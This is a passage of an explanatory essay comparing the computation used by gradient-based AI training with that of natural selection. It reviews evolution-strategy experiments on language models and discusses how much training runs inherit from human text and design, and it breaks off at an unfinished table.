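All three answers use the same factor of 2, so the computer needs to work it out only once. In a network with many layers, each unit has one such factor that sums up its effect on everything after it. The computer starts from the error and works backwards, using the factors of one layer to get those of the layer before. For about the cost of three forward runs, it gets a slope for every parameter, however many there are. (It has to keep the results of the forward run in memory until then.)

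A scored trial takes one forward run and gives one number. To get all nine slopes from scores alone, the computer would run the network once as it stands, then once for each parameter with only that parameter changed slightly. That is ten runs, or 120 FLOP per house instead of 36. GPT-3 would need 175 billion runs instead of the equivalent of three, which is about 60 billion times as much computation.

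But selection needs only changes that happen to help, not every slope, so a fairer comparison is how much each method improves the network for a given amount of computation.

### A bowl in many dimensions

A simple test problem makes this comparison exact. Let the error of a model with *d* parameters be:

error = x1² + x2² + … + x*d*²

With two parameters, a graph of this function is a round bowl. The lowest point is where every parameter is zero, and the error is the square of the distance to it.

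The slope for each parameter is twice its value. If gradient descent subtracts a quarter of the slope from each one, *x* becomes *x* − 2*x*/4 = *x*/2. Every parameter halves in one step, so the distance to the lowest point halves too. If it subtracts a tenth of the slope instead, halving the distance takes four steps, and in both cases the number of steps is the same for any *d*.

The most basic evolution strategy adds a small random number to every parameter, keeps the new version if the error is lower, and otherwise goes back to the old one. When the number of parameters, *d*, is large, almost every random move is nearly at right angles to the direction of the lowest point. Typically, only about 1/√*d* of the move's length points towards or away from that point. The rest is sideways, and a long sideways move ends up higher on the bowl. The best length for a move at a distance *R* from the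 lowest point is about 1.2*R*/√*d*.

These two effects multiply. The length of a move is proportional to *R*/√*d*, and a fraction 1/√*d* of that length is progress, so progress is proportional to *R*/*d*. At the best length, about 27% of trials succeed, and the average trial shortens the distance by about 0.2/*d* of its current value. Halving the distance takes ln 2 ÷ (0.2/*d*), or about 3.5*d* trials.

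| Parameters (*d*) | Forward runs to halve the distance, gradient descent | Forward runs to halve the distance, basic evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | about 30 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 3,500 |
| 1 million | 3 | 3.5 million |
| 175 billion | 3 | 6 × 10^11 |

The gradient column assumes the best case, in which gradient descent needs only one step. If the bowl is much steeper in some directions than in others, gradient descent also needs more steps. But the dependence on *d* extends to other functions. In *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) studied a method that compares the error at one point with the error at a random point nearby and moves accordingly. They proved that it usually needs at most about *d* times as many steps as standard gradient methods.

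Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization* that cleverer methods cannot avoid this in general. They studied noisy problems in which the searcher can score two versions under identical conditions. After a given number of trials, the remaining error is up to about √*d* times larger than with gradients. The error falls with the square root of the number of trials, so making up a √*d*-fold difference takes about *d* times as many trials. For the hardest of these problems, no method based on such pairs of scores does substantially better.

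Both results are for *convex* functions, which are shaped like a bowl and have no separate valleys for a search to get stuck in. The error of a large neural network is not convex, and nothing suggests an animal's fitness is either. Duchi and colleagues also require both versions to face the same noise, which doesn't happen in nature, because two animals never meet exactly the same weather and predators.

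### Where the contrast weakens

In a sexual population, each organism's survival and reproduction depend on thousands of genes at once, and recombination keeps placing each gene in new combinations. Carriers of a helpful gene leave slightly more offspring on average across these combinations. Selection thus responds to something like a slope for each gene, its average effect on the number of offspring, though nobody calculates it. *Analytic approach to the evolutionary effects of genetic exchange* finds that recombination can make evolution dramatically faster in a model with a finite population, but notes that in real organisms recombination may also join fragments that do not work together.

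Learning in fewer generations does not necessarily save computation, however. In MacKay's model, selection takes on the order of √*G* generations to get most positions right, and the population has to be larger than about √*G* to keep chance from swamping selection at each position. Together, these require on the order of *G* lives. A program that flips each position of a single genome in turn and keeps the improvements also needs *G* trials. Andrews and Salzberg's *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution* generalises MacKay's analysis to compare genetic algorithms, which recombine solutions, with methods that improve one solution by random changes.

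The comparison changes if luck affects the scores in the 10,000-position example as much as the genes do, with a standard deviation of 50. Flipping one position changes the true score by only 1, so the program would need about 20,000 runs of each version to determine with reasonable confidence which is better, or 400 million runs for all the positions. The sexual population needs only about twice as many lives as before, because every life contributes to the test of every gene. Natural fitness is very noisy, so recombination probably greatly reduced the number of lives evolution needed.

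The number of parameters can also overstate how hard the problem is. If only 1,000 directions affect the error of a model with 175 billion parameters, random changes in the other directions do no harm. The basic evolution strategy then needs about 3,500 trials to halve the distance, instead of 6 × 10^11. Only experiments on real networks can show how many directions affect the error.

Evolution searched among genomes, which are far smaller than a full set of settings for a brain's synapses. Cotra considered whether developers could do the same by training a model that has about as many parameters as the genome has bytes but does as much computation as a brain. She was sceptical, partly because she did not know whether gradient descent could search such a space effectively, or whether gradients would even be usable there.

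Gradient descent requires that a small change in a parameter lead to a small, calculable change in the error. Natural selection could never have used it. A base in DNA is one of four chemicals, so it cannot change by a small fraction, and no one has a formula that relates a gene, through the growth of a brain, to the number of an animal's grandchildren.

Even when a computer does the scoring, the slope may be useless. Suppose the house-price network is scored by how many houses it prices to within 1,000 pounds. A tiny change in a parameter almost never moves a house across that line, so the slope is zero nearly everywhere and gradient descent leaves the parameters unchanged. Selection can still use the score, because some of the hundred altered copies will price a few more houses within that range. Developers avoid the problem by choosing an error that changes smoothly, if one exists.

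In games, backpropagation can often cover only part of the path from the network's weights to the final result. In Go, it works inside the network that chooses the moves, but not through the rules of the game. A program that learns only from wins and losses has to compare many games to estimate which moves helped. This kind of learning is closer to selection because each game, like each life, ends in a single score.

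### How much of the gap slopes could explain

Evolution's search had at most about 3 × 10^9 positions to set, one for each pair of bases. If the bowl's rule applied in full, searching without slopes would have taken about 3 × 10^9 times as much computation as searching with them, which is 9.5 of the 14.3 orders of magnitude between evolution and Grok 4. The factor would be smaller if recombination tested positions efficiently, or if only some positions affected intelligence, which is nearly certain. If no usable slopes existed, there would be no gradient method to compare with. Slopes could therefore account for between none and about two-thirds of the gap, and the upper figure relies on a function chosen for its simplicity.

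The number of lives suggests that something else matters more. On a bowl with 3 × 10^9 dimensions, the basic evolution strategy halves the distance to the minimum in about 10^10 trials, so reducing it a millionfold takes twenty halvings, or 2 × 10^11 trials. Evolution had 10^31 lives, 5 × 10^19 times as many. One explanation is that most of those lives added almost nothing to the search for intelligence because of ecology, noise and selection for other things, which an engineer could reduce without gradients. The other is that the search was far harder than descending a bowl, in which case the bowl doesn't show how well gradient descent would have done.

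The ratio between the two methods' computation depends on how many parameters matter, so no single multiplier converts one into the other. On the bowl, the ratio is about 10 for a model the size of the house-price network and 2 × 10^11 for one the size of GPT-3. It falls to about 1,200 if only 1,000 of GPT-3's directions matter. Doubling the number of parameters that matter doubles the ratio without improving either method.

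## Experiments that train the same network with and without gradients

Researchers can measure how much computation gradients save by training a network twice on the same task, once with backpropagation and once using only its scores. They can't run this test when comparing AI training with evolution.

### One update of an evolution strategy

The basic strategy on the bowl kept a random change if it helped and otherwise threw it away. Researchers now use a version that learns from failures too. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, apply it to language models in four steps:

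1. Make *N* copies of the network and add random noise to every parameter of each copy.
2. Run every copy on the same questions and score its answers.
3. Turn each score into a weight by subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation, so that copies below the average get negative weights.
4. Multiply each copy's noise by its weight, average the results over all the copies, and add a small multiple of this average to the original network.

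The table shows a worked example of one update to parameters A and B of the house-price network, with four copies and invented scores (higher is better).

| Copy | Noise in A | Noise in B | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 | 6 | +1.26 |
| 2 | −1 | +1 | 2 | −1.26 |
| 3 | +0.5 | −1 | 5 | +0.63 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −1 | 3 | −0.63 |

For A, weight times noise averages 0.79, so A goes up. Copy 2 contributes as much to this as copy 1, because its bad score with a lower A is also evidence that A should be higher. For B, the products cancel, so B doesn't change. With enough copies, the average points along the slope of the score, smoothed over the range of the noise. The average is mostly chance when there are few copies, and its error grows with the number of parameters, as *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) proves.

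### Atari games, robots and forward-only tuning

In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI tested an evolution strategy in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They trained networks from random parameters on 51 Atari games and compared them with A3C, a reinforcement learning method that uses backpropagation. On most games, the evolution strategy needed 3 to 10 times as much play to match A3C's final scores. But it needed only about a third of the computation per frame, because it didn't use backpropagation or a second network to predict future scores, so its total computation was between one and about three times A3C's. In a run with roughly equal computation, it did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

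Salimans and colleagues also trained simulated robots to move. The evolution strategy needed up to ten times as much experience as TRPO, another gradient-based method, to train the harder robots, but as little as a third of the experience TRPO needed for the simplest ones.

Gradients have a larger advantage when a network learns from labelled examples. In a 2017 experiment described by Qiu and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues used an evolution strategy to train an image network with about three million parameters. The strategy performed almost as well as ordinary gradient descent, but only with a large population. Qiu and colleagues report that this early work used populations of 10,000 or more. Scoring 10,000 copies of the network on a set of examples takes about 3,300 times as much computation as one gradient step on the same examples.

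*Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, by Sadhika Malladi and colleagues (2023), tuned existing language models with a forward-only method called MeZO. At each step, MeZO runs the model once with noise added to all the parameters and once with the same noise subtracted, then adjusts the parameters according to the difference between the two errors. It came close to ordinary tuning on many tasks and used up to 12 times less memory. One of the smaller models was tuned for 100,000 steps with MeZO, against 1,000 with backpropagation. A MeZO step takes two forward runs and a gradient step takes the equivalent of three, so MeZO used at least 67 times as much computation, and more if it also used more examples per step.

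Yet Malladi and colleagues reported that training without backpropagation cut GPU-hours by up to half on large models. Backpropagation has to store results from the forward pass, which can force developers to spread a model over more chips. The ratio of chip time between the two methods can therefore be very different from the ratio of FLOP.

### Tuning language models with right-or-wrong scores

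The recent experiments mostly compare evolution strategies with *GRPO*, a standard reinforcement learning method for language models. In GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and backpropagation makes the words of the better answers more likely. An evolution strategy varies the parameters rather than the words, but both methods use a single score for each whole answer.

Learning from an answer takes less computation without gradients. *Neural Thickets* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter per token for an evolution strategy and 8 for GRPO. The 8 for GRPO is the usual 6 for training plus 2 for a forward run of an unchanged reference model. An evolution strategy can therefore try four times as many answers with the same computation.

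Qiu and colleagues tuned seven models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines given numbers to reach a target (e.g. 100 × (6 + 3) + 50 = 950). They used only 30 copies per update and 200 training questions. After the same number of scored answers, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 21.4 for GRPO and 17.9 for PPO, an older method. On the smallest model, the evolution strategy raised accuracy from 0.1% to 14.4%, and GRPO raised it to 0.5%.

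In most cases, the evolution strategy reached the accuracy of the gradient methods with less than 20% as many scored answers. Each answer took a quarter of the computation that GRPO needs, so in those cases the evolution strategy used less than 5% of GRPO's FLOP.

This result did not hold up well when Abdi, Gupta and colleagues repeated part of the experiment in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (January 2026). They used Qiu and colleagues' code for the evolution strategy but a different implementation of GRPO. Two of their models closely match models used in the original study.

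| Countdown accuracy (%) | Evolution strategy | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qiu and colleagues | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Abdi and colleagues | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Qiu and colleagues | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Abdi and colleagues | 15.2 | 37.6 |

Abdi and colleagues report the peak score during training, which slightly inflates the results for both methods. But GRPO's score on the Qwen model nearly quadrupled, so the gradient baseline in the original comparison was probably weak. On three sets of mathematics problems, they found GRPO ahead by 0.3 to 4.1 points in five of six comparisons, after a similar number of updates.

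*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) reports that the evolution strategy outperformed GRPO when tuning a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks, but used more computation. The evolution strategy again used 30 copies of the model. After 100 updates, with 3.72 times GRPO's FLOP, it scored higher on Countdown (75.1% to 74.5%), mathematics (72.4% to 68.8%) and reading comprehension (87.2% to 86.6%), but lower on chemistry (68.1% to 74.9%). After 300 updates, with 11.16 times the FLOP, it scored higher on all four. Matching GRPO thus took at most 3.72 times as much computation on three tasks, and between 3.72 and 11.16 times as much on chemistry.

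Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, compared an evolution strategy with GRPO at equal FLOP, using 32 copies of the model for the evolution strategy and 8 answers per question for GRPO. Tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 70.3% to 78.1% with GRPO and to 73.2% with the evolution strategy. The evolution strategy slightly lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score, from 91.8% to 91.0%.

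The evolution strategy overtook GRPO when Ba and colleagues counted a question as solved if any of 32 answers was right. Averaged over six tasks, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 80.9% of questions after tuning with the evolution strategy, 79.9% after GRPO and 80.2% with no tuning. GRPO seems to make a model more reliable at solutions it already tends to find, but less likely to find rarer ones. Which method looks more efficient therefore depends on whether the user wants one good answer or can check many.

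### Forgetting

Two networks with the same score on the task they were tuned for may perform differently on other tasks. Abdi and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description. With the evolution strategy, Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling with further training, to about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

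They blame the size of the changes. After 500 updates, the evolution strategy had moved the parameters about 1,000 times as far as GRPO. Hoy and colleagues found a ratio of about 100, and Ba and colleagues about 40. Hoy and colleagues explain most of the movement as a random walk. If a parameter has no effect on the score, the weights applied to its noise are unrelated to that noise. The weighted average over 30 copies is still rarely exactly zero, so the parameter drifts a little at every update, as a gene with no effect on survival drifts in a population.

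It is less clear whether drift destroys abilities. After Hoy and colleagues tuned their model on all four tasks in turn, its score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and risen to 78.3% with GRPO. On a test of following instructions, its score rose 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell 1.3 with GRPO. Ba and colleagues found that performance on tasks outside the training set mostly survived, and they suspect that Abdi and colleagues saw overfitting to 200 training questions. Like natural selection, the evolution strategy protects only the traits that affect the score. The forgetting is probably real but depends on how long the training runs and how much data it uses.

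### A language model trained from scratch

All these language models had already been pretrained with gradients. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, trained a small language model from random parameters without gradients.

They first had to make training with large populations faster. If every copy has separate noise for every parameter, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers instead of calculating. Their method, EGGROLL, builds the noise for each table of parameters from two short lists of random numbers, multiplying an entry from one by an entry from the other. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns then needs 8,192 random numbers per copy instead of 16.8 million. The copies can share most of the arithmetic, and each adds a small correction. For models with a billion parameters, this made training with large populations over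 a hundred times faster. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that at a width of 4,096, the method makes the estimated slope only 0.098% noisier.

The network had six layers, each 256 units wide, and predicted text one character at a time. It used only 8-bit integers. Rounding to integers makes the gradient zero nearly everywhere, so ordinary backpropagation cannot train such a network directly. Sarkar and colleagues tried populations from 2 to 1,048,576, always with 16 text sequences per update. The population of 2 did much worse than the large ones.

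The best score without gradients was 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the network's predictions (lower is better). A network of the same depth and width, trained with backpropagation on equally large batches, scored 3.58. Training with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as backpropagation.

The ratio in arithmetic is much larger. If each of the 1,048,576 copies in the population reads one of the 16 sequences, each sequence gets 65,536 forward runs. Backpropagation needs the equivalent of three forward runs per sequence, so the evolution strategy did about 22,000 times as much arithmetic, assuming the two networks need a similar amount per character. The ratio in GPU-hours is probably smaller because a tiny network reading 16 sequences leaves most of a GPU idle, while a million copies keep it busy.

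Both numbers are rough, because the baseline was a different kind of network, a Transformer with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the two final scores were not equal. Sarkar and colleagues also trained the baseline with plain gradient descent, while developers normally train language models with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. A better baseline would have needed even less compute. Both networks were also very weak compared with large language models, which score below 1 bit per byte.

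Sarkar and colleagues also tuned existing models. With equal time on one GPU, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 35% on Countdown with their method and 23% with GRPO. Because their method stores less, it could generate 1,024 answers at once, compared with 64 for GRPO. If each update used one batch of that size, their method generated about 11 times as many answers as GRPO and used 2.7 times as much computation. For a model with 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, where their method also scored higher, the same calculation gives 6.1 times as much computation.

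### The ratios beside the gap

The next table shows the ratio of computation used without gradients to computation used with them. For comparison, the last row gives the ratio of evolution's computation to that of Grok 4's final training run.

| Comparison | Ratio of computation | Orders of magnitude | Result without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues' language models on Countdown | Less than 0.05 | Below −1.3 | Equal, but against a weak baseline |
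| Ba and colleagues' language models at equal FLOP | 1 | 0 | Mostly worse on single answers, better over 32 |
| Salimans and colleagues on Atari | 1 to 3 | 0 to 0.5 | Equal on most games |
| Sarkar and colleagues' tuned models | 2.7 and 6.1 | 0.4 and 0.8 | Better |
| Hoy and colleagues, 100 and 300 updates | 3.7 and 11 | 0.6 and 1.0 | Better on three tasks, then on all four |
| Malladi and colleagues' smaller model | At least 67 | At least 1.8 | Close on many tasks |
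| Sarkar and colleagues' model from scratch | 180 in GPU-hours; about 22,000 in arithmetic | 2.3; 4.3 | Better, with a different network |
| Evolution and Grok 4 | 2 × 10^14 | 14.3 | Not comparable |

The largest ratio in these experiments, 22,000, is far smaller than the gap. Multiplying Grok 4's training computation by 22,000 gives 10^31 FLOP, one ten-billionth of the estimate for evolution.

But the ratio may grow with the size of the network. The Transformer in Sarkar and colleagues' experiment had about 4.7 million parameters by a standard formula (12 × layers × width²), and GPT-3 has 37,000 times as many. If the ratio grew in proportion to the number of parameters, training GPT-3 without gradients would take about 8 × 10^8 times as much computation as training it with them. That is about nine of the 17.5 orders of magnitude between GPT-3's training compute and evolution's computation.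 Nobody has shown whether the ratio grows this way.

### Why most of the ratios are small

Tuning leaves very little for the search to do. Alibaba, which developed the Qwen2.5 models, trained them on up to 18 trillion tokens. With that much text, the 7B version took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Qiu and colleagues scored 30 copies on 200 questions in each of 500 updates, or 3 million answers. At an assumed 500 tokens per answer, this comes to:

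(3 × 10^6) × 500 × 2 × (7.6 × 10^9) = 2 × 10^19 FLOP

Gradient descent therefore accounted for about 99.997% of the computation used to produce the finished model. According to *Neural Thickets*, good settings for particular tasks are densely packed around a pretrained network's parameters, so a random change has a fair chance of landing near one.

Experiments also suggest that few parameters matter in tuning. Ba and colleagues undid the smallest 78–93% of the changes the evolution strategy made, and performance on the tuned task stayed broadly the same. Larger models could also be tuned with fewer copies. With 16 copies instead of 64, the average reward was 0.035 lower for a model with half a billion parameters, but only 0.003 lower for one with 3 billion. If every parameter mattered equally, the larger model should have needed more copies.

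Reinforcement learning also provides little information for computing gradients. A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit, whether the answer is ten tokens long or a thousand, while pretraining provides an error for every token. Salimans and colleagues' result suggests that this difference matters a great deal. Their networks started from random parameters, with no earlier gradient training, and the ratio was still only about 1 to 3. Malladi and colleagues started from a pretrained model but had a detailed error for every example, and their ratio was at least 67.

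Sparse scores can also hinder evolution strategies. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that with right-or-wrong scores, training fails below a minimum population, because an update may contain no copy whose score gives any information about its noise. With a finely graded error, population size hardly matters if the total number of trials stays the same.

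Finally, evolution strategies are much better engineered than natural selection. Every copy in Qiu and colleagues' experiments faced the same questions and always chose its most probable next token, so luck did not affect the comparison. The program also had an exact record of how each copy differed from the original, and used the failures to calculate the next update. In natural selection, luck averages out only over many lives. Recombination helps, but the next parent is never a weighted average of the whole population. Engineers are also still improving the algorithms. Kaya and Hashemi score each random change once instead of twice, which raised GSM8K scores by 2.9 to 14.1 points in the same training time on models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

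The experiments therefore measure what gradients add to an already efficient search. The difference between that search and natural selection could account for some of the missing ten orders of magnitude.

### What nobody has tested

No published experiment trains the same network from scratch with and without gradients, to the same error, and counts all the FLOP. Sarkar and colleagues come closest, but their baseline differs in architecture, arithmetic and final score. A useful experiment would train small Transformers with Adam and with an evolution strategy at 5 million, 50 million and 500 million parameters. If the FLOP ratio rose tenfold at each step, gradients could account for a large part of the gap at the size of today's models. If it stayed near 22,000, they would account for about four orders of magnitude.

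A second missing experiment would compare an evolution strategy with something closer to natural selection, in which each variant meets different conditions, survives partly by luck, and affects the next generation only through its offspring. All the experiments here also adjust the parameters of a network that people had already designed, and none searches for a compact genome that grows a network able to learn.

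## What a training run inherits from people

People designed the networks in all these experiments and wrote most of the text from which the language models had learned. Evolution had no such help, since the earliest nervous systems, which were probably simple nets of nerve cells, had no more advanced ones to copy. A language model's parameters start out random, but nearly all its training examples came from people or from other models that had learned from people. People also chose the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, and decided that these models should learn by predicting the next token.

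The low training compute may therefore show only that copying existing intelligence takes little computation. AI developers copy models in a similar way. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took 3% as much computation to train. DistilBERT needed BERT to imitate, so the savings don't show that its developers had a search method thirty times as efficient as the one behind BERT. If language models copy people as DistilBERT copied BERT, most of the computation behind them took place during evolution.

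In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that language models mimic people who understand the world but don't learn how the world works. He reasons that text records what somebody did in a situation, so a model trained on it can predict what a person would say but not what would happen. Patel disagreed, because he thinks a network could not reproduce trillions of words of human text without building a model of the world.

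People also learn by copying. Patel cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's point that an Arctic hunter could never work out alone how to find, kill and safely prepare a seal, and has to imitate older hunters. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to the trial and error by which all animals learn. So a model that copies may be as intelligent as a person who copies. But anyone who judges a training method by the ratio of computation credits the method with work that people did.

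### The cost of the text

One response is to add the writers' work to the cost of training. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the figure that Patel uses in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). Suppose each token took one second of a person's effort, which is the pace of someone typing 45 words a minute. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the corpus took:

(1.5 × 10^13 tokens) × 1 second × 10^15 FLOP/s = 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP

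That is about 480,000 years of nonstop typing, during which the writers' brains would perform around 400 times the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B. If Grok 4 learned from a corpus of the same size, adding this brain activity narrows its gap with evolution by only 1.5 orders of magnitude. But most writing takes more thought than typing, and the writers first had to grow up and learn. The next table includes progressively more of what made the text possible.

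| What counts towards the cost | FLOP | Gap left (orders of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4's final run | 5 × 10^26 | 14.3 |
| The run and one second of brain activity per token | 1.6 × 10^28 | 12.8 |
| Ten seconds of brain activity per token | 1.5 × 10^29 | 11.8 |
| The brains of a billion writers from birth to age 32 | 10^33 | 8.0 |
| All human brains over 300,000 years | 10^35 | 6.0 |
| The evolution of those brains | 10^41 | 0 |

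No row is an obvious place to stop. The second row covers only the time spent at the keyboard, which took the least computation. The text was worth learning from because of the writers' brains and the knowledge that earlier generations had passed on to them. But the last row makes the comparison uninformative, because by that rule anything people make, including a paperclip, takes at least 10^41 FLOP.

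In a podcast episode that StationLM summarises, Patel compares human data to fossil fuel, an analogy he takes from the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever. He uses it to defend language models, arguing that burning a fuel that will run out did not lead civilisation to a dead end. The sum above fails for the same reason that nobody can work out how long oil took to form from the energy needed to pump it.

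To judge whether gradient descent searches better than natural selection, we would need to know how much more computation training would take to reach the same ability without text written by people. Nobody has a good way to estimate that. A company deciding whether it can afford to train a model doesn't need the estimate, because the text already exists.

The amount of information is easier to estimate. At about four bytes per token and one bit of information per byte, the corpus holds 6 × 10^13 bits, which is 10,000 times the capacity of the human genome. A model keeps only a small part of this. Patel calculates that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 has room for about 0.07 bits per token, or 10^12 bits in total, which is still more than 100 times the genome's capacity. But many of those bits must be facts about places, products and celebrities, so the total does not measure how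 much the text helped with reasoning.

The help from people has also been increasing. Developers now filter their training text heavily and pay experts to write more of it. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes tries to explain why the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 today. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for five, running them more efficiently on the chips for two and a half, and better data for eight. Byrnes says he did not check these guesses carefully and has never trained a language model. But Epoch AI also suspects that most of the measured improvement in AI software comes from better data. Epoch AI is not certain, because some studies tried to leave out models that had learned from other models' output and still found very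 fast progress. If its suspicion is right, much of the apparent progress in searching comes from choosing better data for models to copy.

### Go without human games

The original AlphaGo learned first from the games of strong human players. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and neither did AlphaZero, a later version that also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. To test the value of copying human play, DeepMind, which built all three, trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict experts' moves. This network was stronger at first, but the one that learned from self-play overtook it within a day.

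In his interview with Patel, Sutton says AlphaZero improved on AlphaGo because it did not use human knowledge. He sees this as an example of "the bitter lesson" from his 2019 essay: methods that build in human knowledge do well for a while, then lose to general methods that can use more computation. In Go, at least, copying people does not explain the low training compute. AlphaGo Zero's gap with evolution is as large as GPT-3's, although only GPT-3 had human text to learn from.

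But AlphaGo Zero's programmers gave it the exact rules of Go, so it could always work out which moves were legal and what position each would lead to. They also gave it a fast simulator, which let it play 29 million games. Two people taking ten seconds over each move would need about 1,800 years to play that many. Every game also ended with a clear winner, unlike most situations in life.

The search procedure was probably the most valuable thing AlphaGo Zero inherited from people. Before each move, the program ran the network many times to examine possible continuations, and this search usually found a better move than the network would have chosen by itself. Training then adjusted the network to agree with the search, and the stronger network made the next search stronger. The search that people had designed therefore gave the network slightly better play to learn from at every stage.

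DeepMind later removed one of these advantages. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, matched it at Go without being given the rules for its search. It looked ahead using a model of the game that it had learned, though the real game still enforced the rules and determined the winner. Patel raised with Sutton the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero had to train separately for each game. Sutton answered that DeepMind had not been trying to build one player for all of them. But he also said that no current method generalises well from one situation to another by itself. In his view, when a network does generalise well, researchers have tried different designs until they found one that worked. A training run inherits that work from people too, even when it uses self-play.

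Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, agrees with some of Sutton's criticism of language models but is sceptical of AlphaZero as a counterexample because Go is closed and bound by rules, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025). This limits what the comparison with evolution can show, since self-play removes human examples but has so far worked best where a programmer can specify the whole environment in a few pages of code.

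### Where learning from nothing stalls

A StarCraft II player has around 10^26 possible actions at each moment and cannot see most of what the opponent is doing, so a network that acts at random almost never finds a strategy that works. DeepMind therefore began AlphaStar's training with recordings of human games. After learning only to imitate people, the network was better than 84% of players, and further training against other versions of itself made it better than 99.8%.

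Copying made AlphaStar a good amateur, and the later training took it most of the way to the top. Byrnes points out in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* that this later training was a complicated combination of several specialised techniques. People had written every part of it except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings.

People can also help a network start learning such a game by choosing what to reward. OpenAI Five learned Dota 2 without recordings of human matches, but its designers gave it points along the way for things like collecting gold and killing opponents. These points gave the network knowledge that people had gained by playing, about which small successes tend to lead to a win.

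At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that failed to learn to use web pages from scratch. It typed and clicked at random and got a reward when it succeeded, but that happened so rarely that it had almost nothing to learn from. Karpathy told Patel that the project came years too early. Developers now train such agents successfully by starting with a language model, which can already represent what is on the page in useful ways.

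This is one engineer's account of a project, and a better algorithm might have worked, but the account fits the results in StarCraft. Without examples or hints, a search may use nearly all its computation before its first useful success. Human text lets a training run skip most of that stage, which evolution had to get through unaided.

### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Most of a language model's training is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then tune it with reinforcement learning, using methods such as GRPO. If reinforcement learning produces abilities that the model did not get from the text, copying explains less of what the model can do.

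DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, nearly isolated the second phase. DeepSeek gave a pretrained model problems whose answers a computer could check. It rewarded correct final answers and a required layout, and showed the model no worked solutions. This reinforcement learning took about 4% as much chip time as pretraining, by DeepSeek's own figures. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, the share of correct answers rose from 15.6% to 71%. Most of the gain therefore came from the model's own attempts, although people had written the problems and their answers, and the pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics.

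Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks reinforcement learning improves with scale as pretraining did. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that results on mathematics contests rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern on a wide variety of tasks, but he gave no figures, and his company sells the models.

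Researchers disagree about how much of this is new ability. In Ba and colleagues' experiment, GRPO made a model of 1.5 billion parameters better at giving the right answer on the first try, without enlarging the set of questions it could solve in 32 tries. R1-Zero's rise may be partly the same effect. But one model that small is weak evidence about the largest ones, so the question remains open. Outsiders cannot settle it from the main developers' records either because, as Epoch AI notes, too little data on the compute used after pretraining is public.

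Sutton would not generalise from mathematics. He grants that a program can have a real goal there, such as finding a proof. But he regards working out the consequences of assumptions as a kind of planning, whereas learning how the physical world behaves requires trying things and seeing what happens.

Amodei expects reinforcement learning to spread beyond mathematics and programming, based on the history of OpenAI's GPT models. GPT-1, the first, learned from a narrow collection of fiction and did poorly on other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and began to generalise. He thinks reinforcement learning is broadening in the same way, from contest problems to many kinds of task.

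Patel asked Amodei why, if models are becoming able to learn on the job, companies build practice environments to teach them to use a web browser or the messaging program Slack. Amodei replied that the aim is enough variety for general skills to emerge, and that nobody is trying to cover every skill. Even so, people design each environment and decide what counts as success. With reinforcement learning, models copy less from human answers, but people have to create new problems for them to practice on.

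### Evolution, a childhood or something between

If a training run inherits so much, it may be wrong to compare it with evolution. Researchers have suggested several natural processes to compare it with, and the choice changes the ratio between the natural process's computation and the training run's by 17 orders of magnitude.

| Natural counterpart of training | Who suggests it | Computation in nature (FLOP) | Relative to Grok 4's final run |
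|---|---|---|---|
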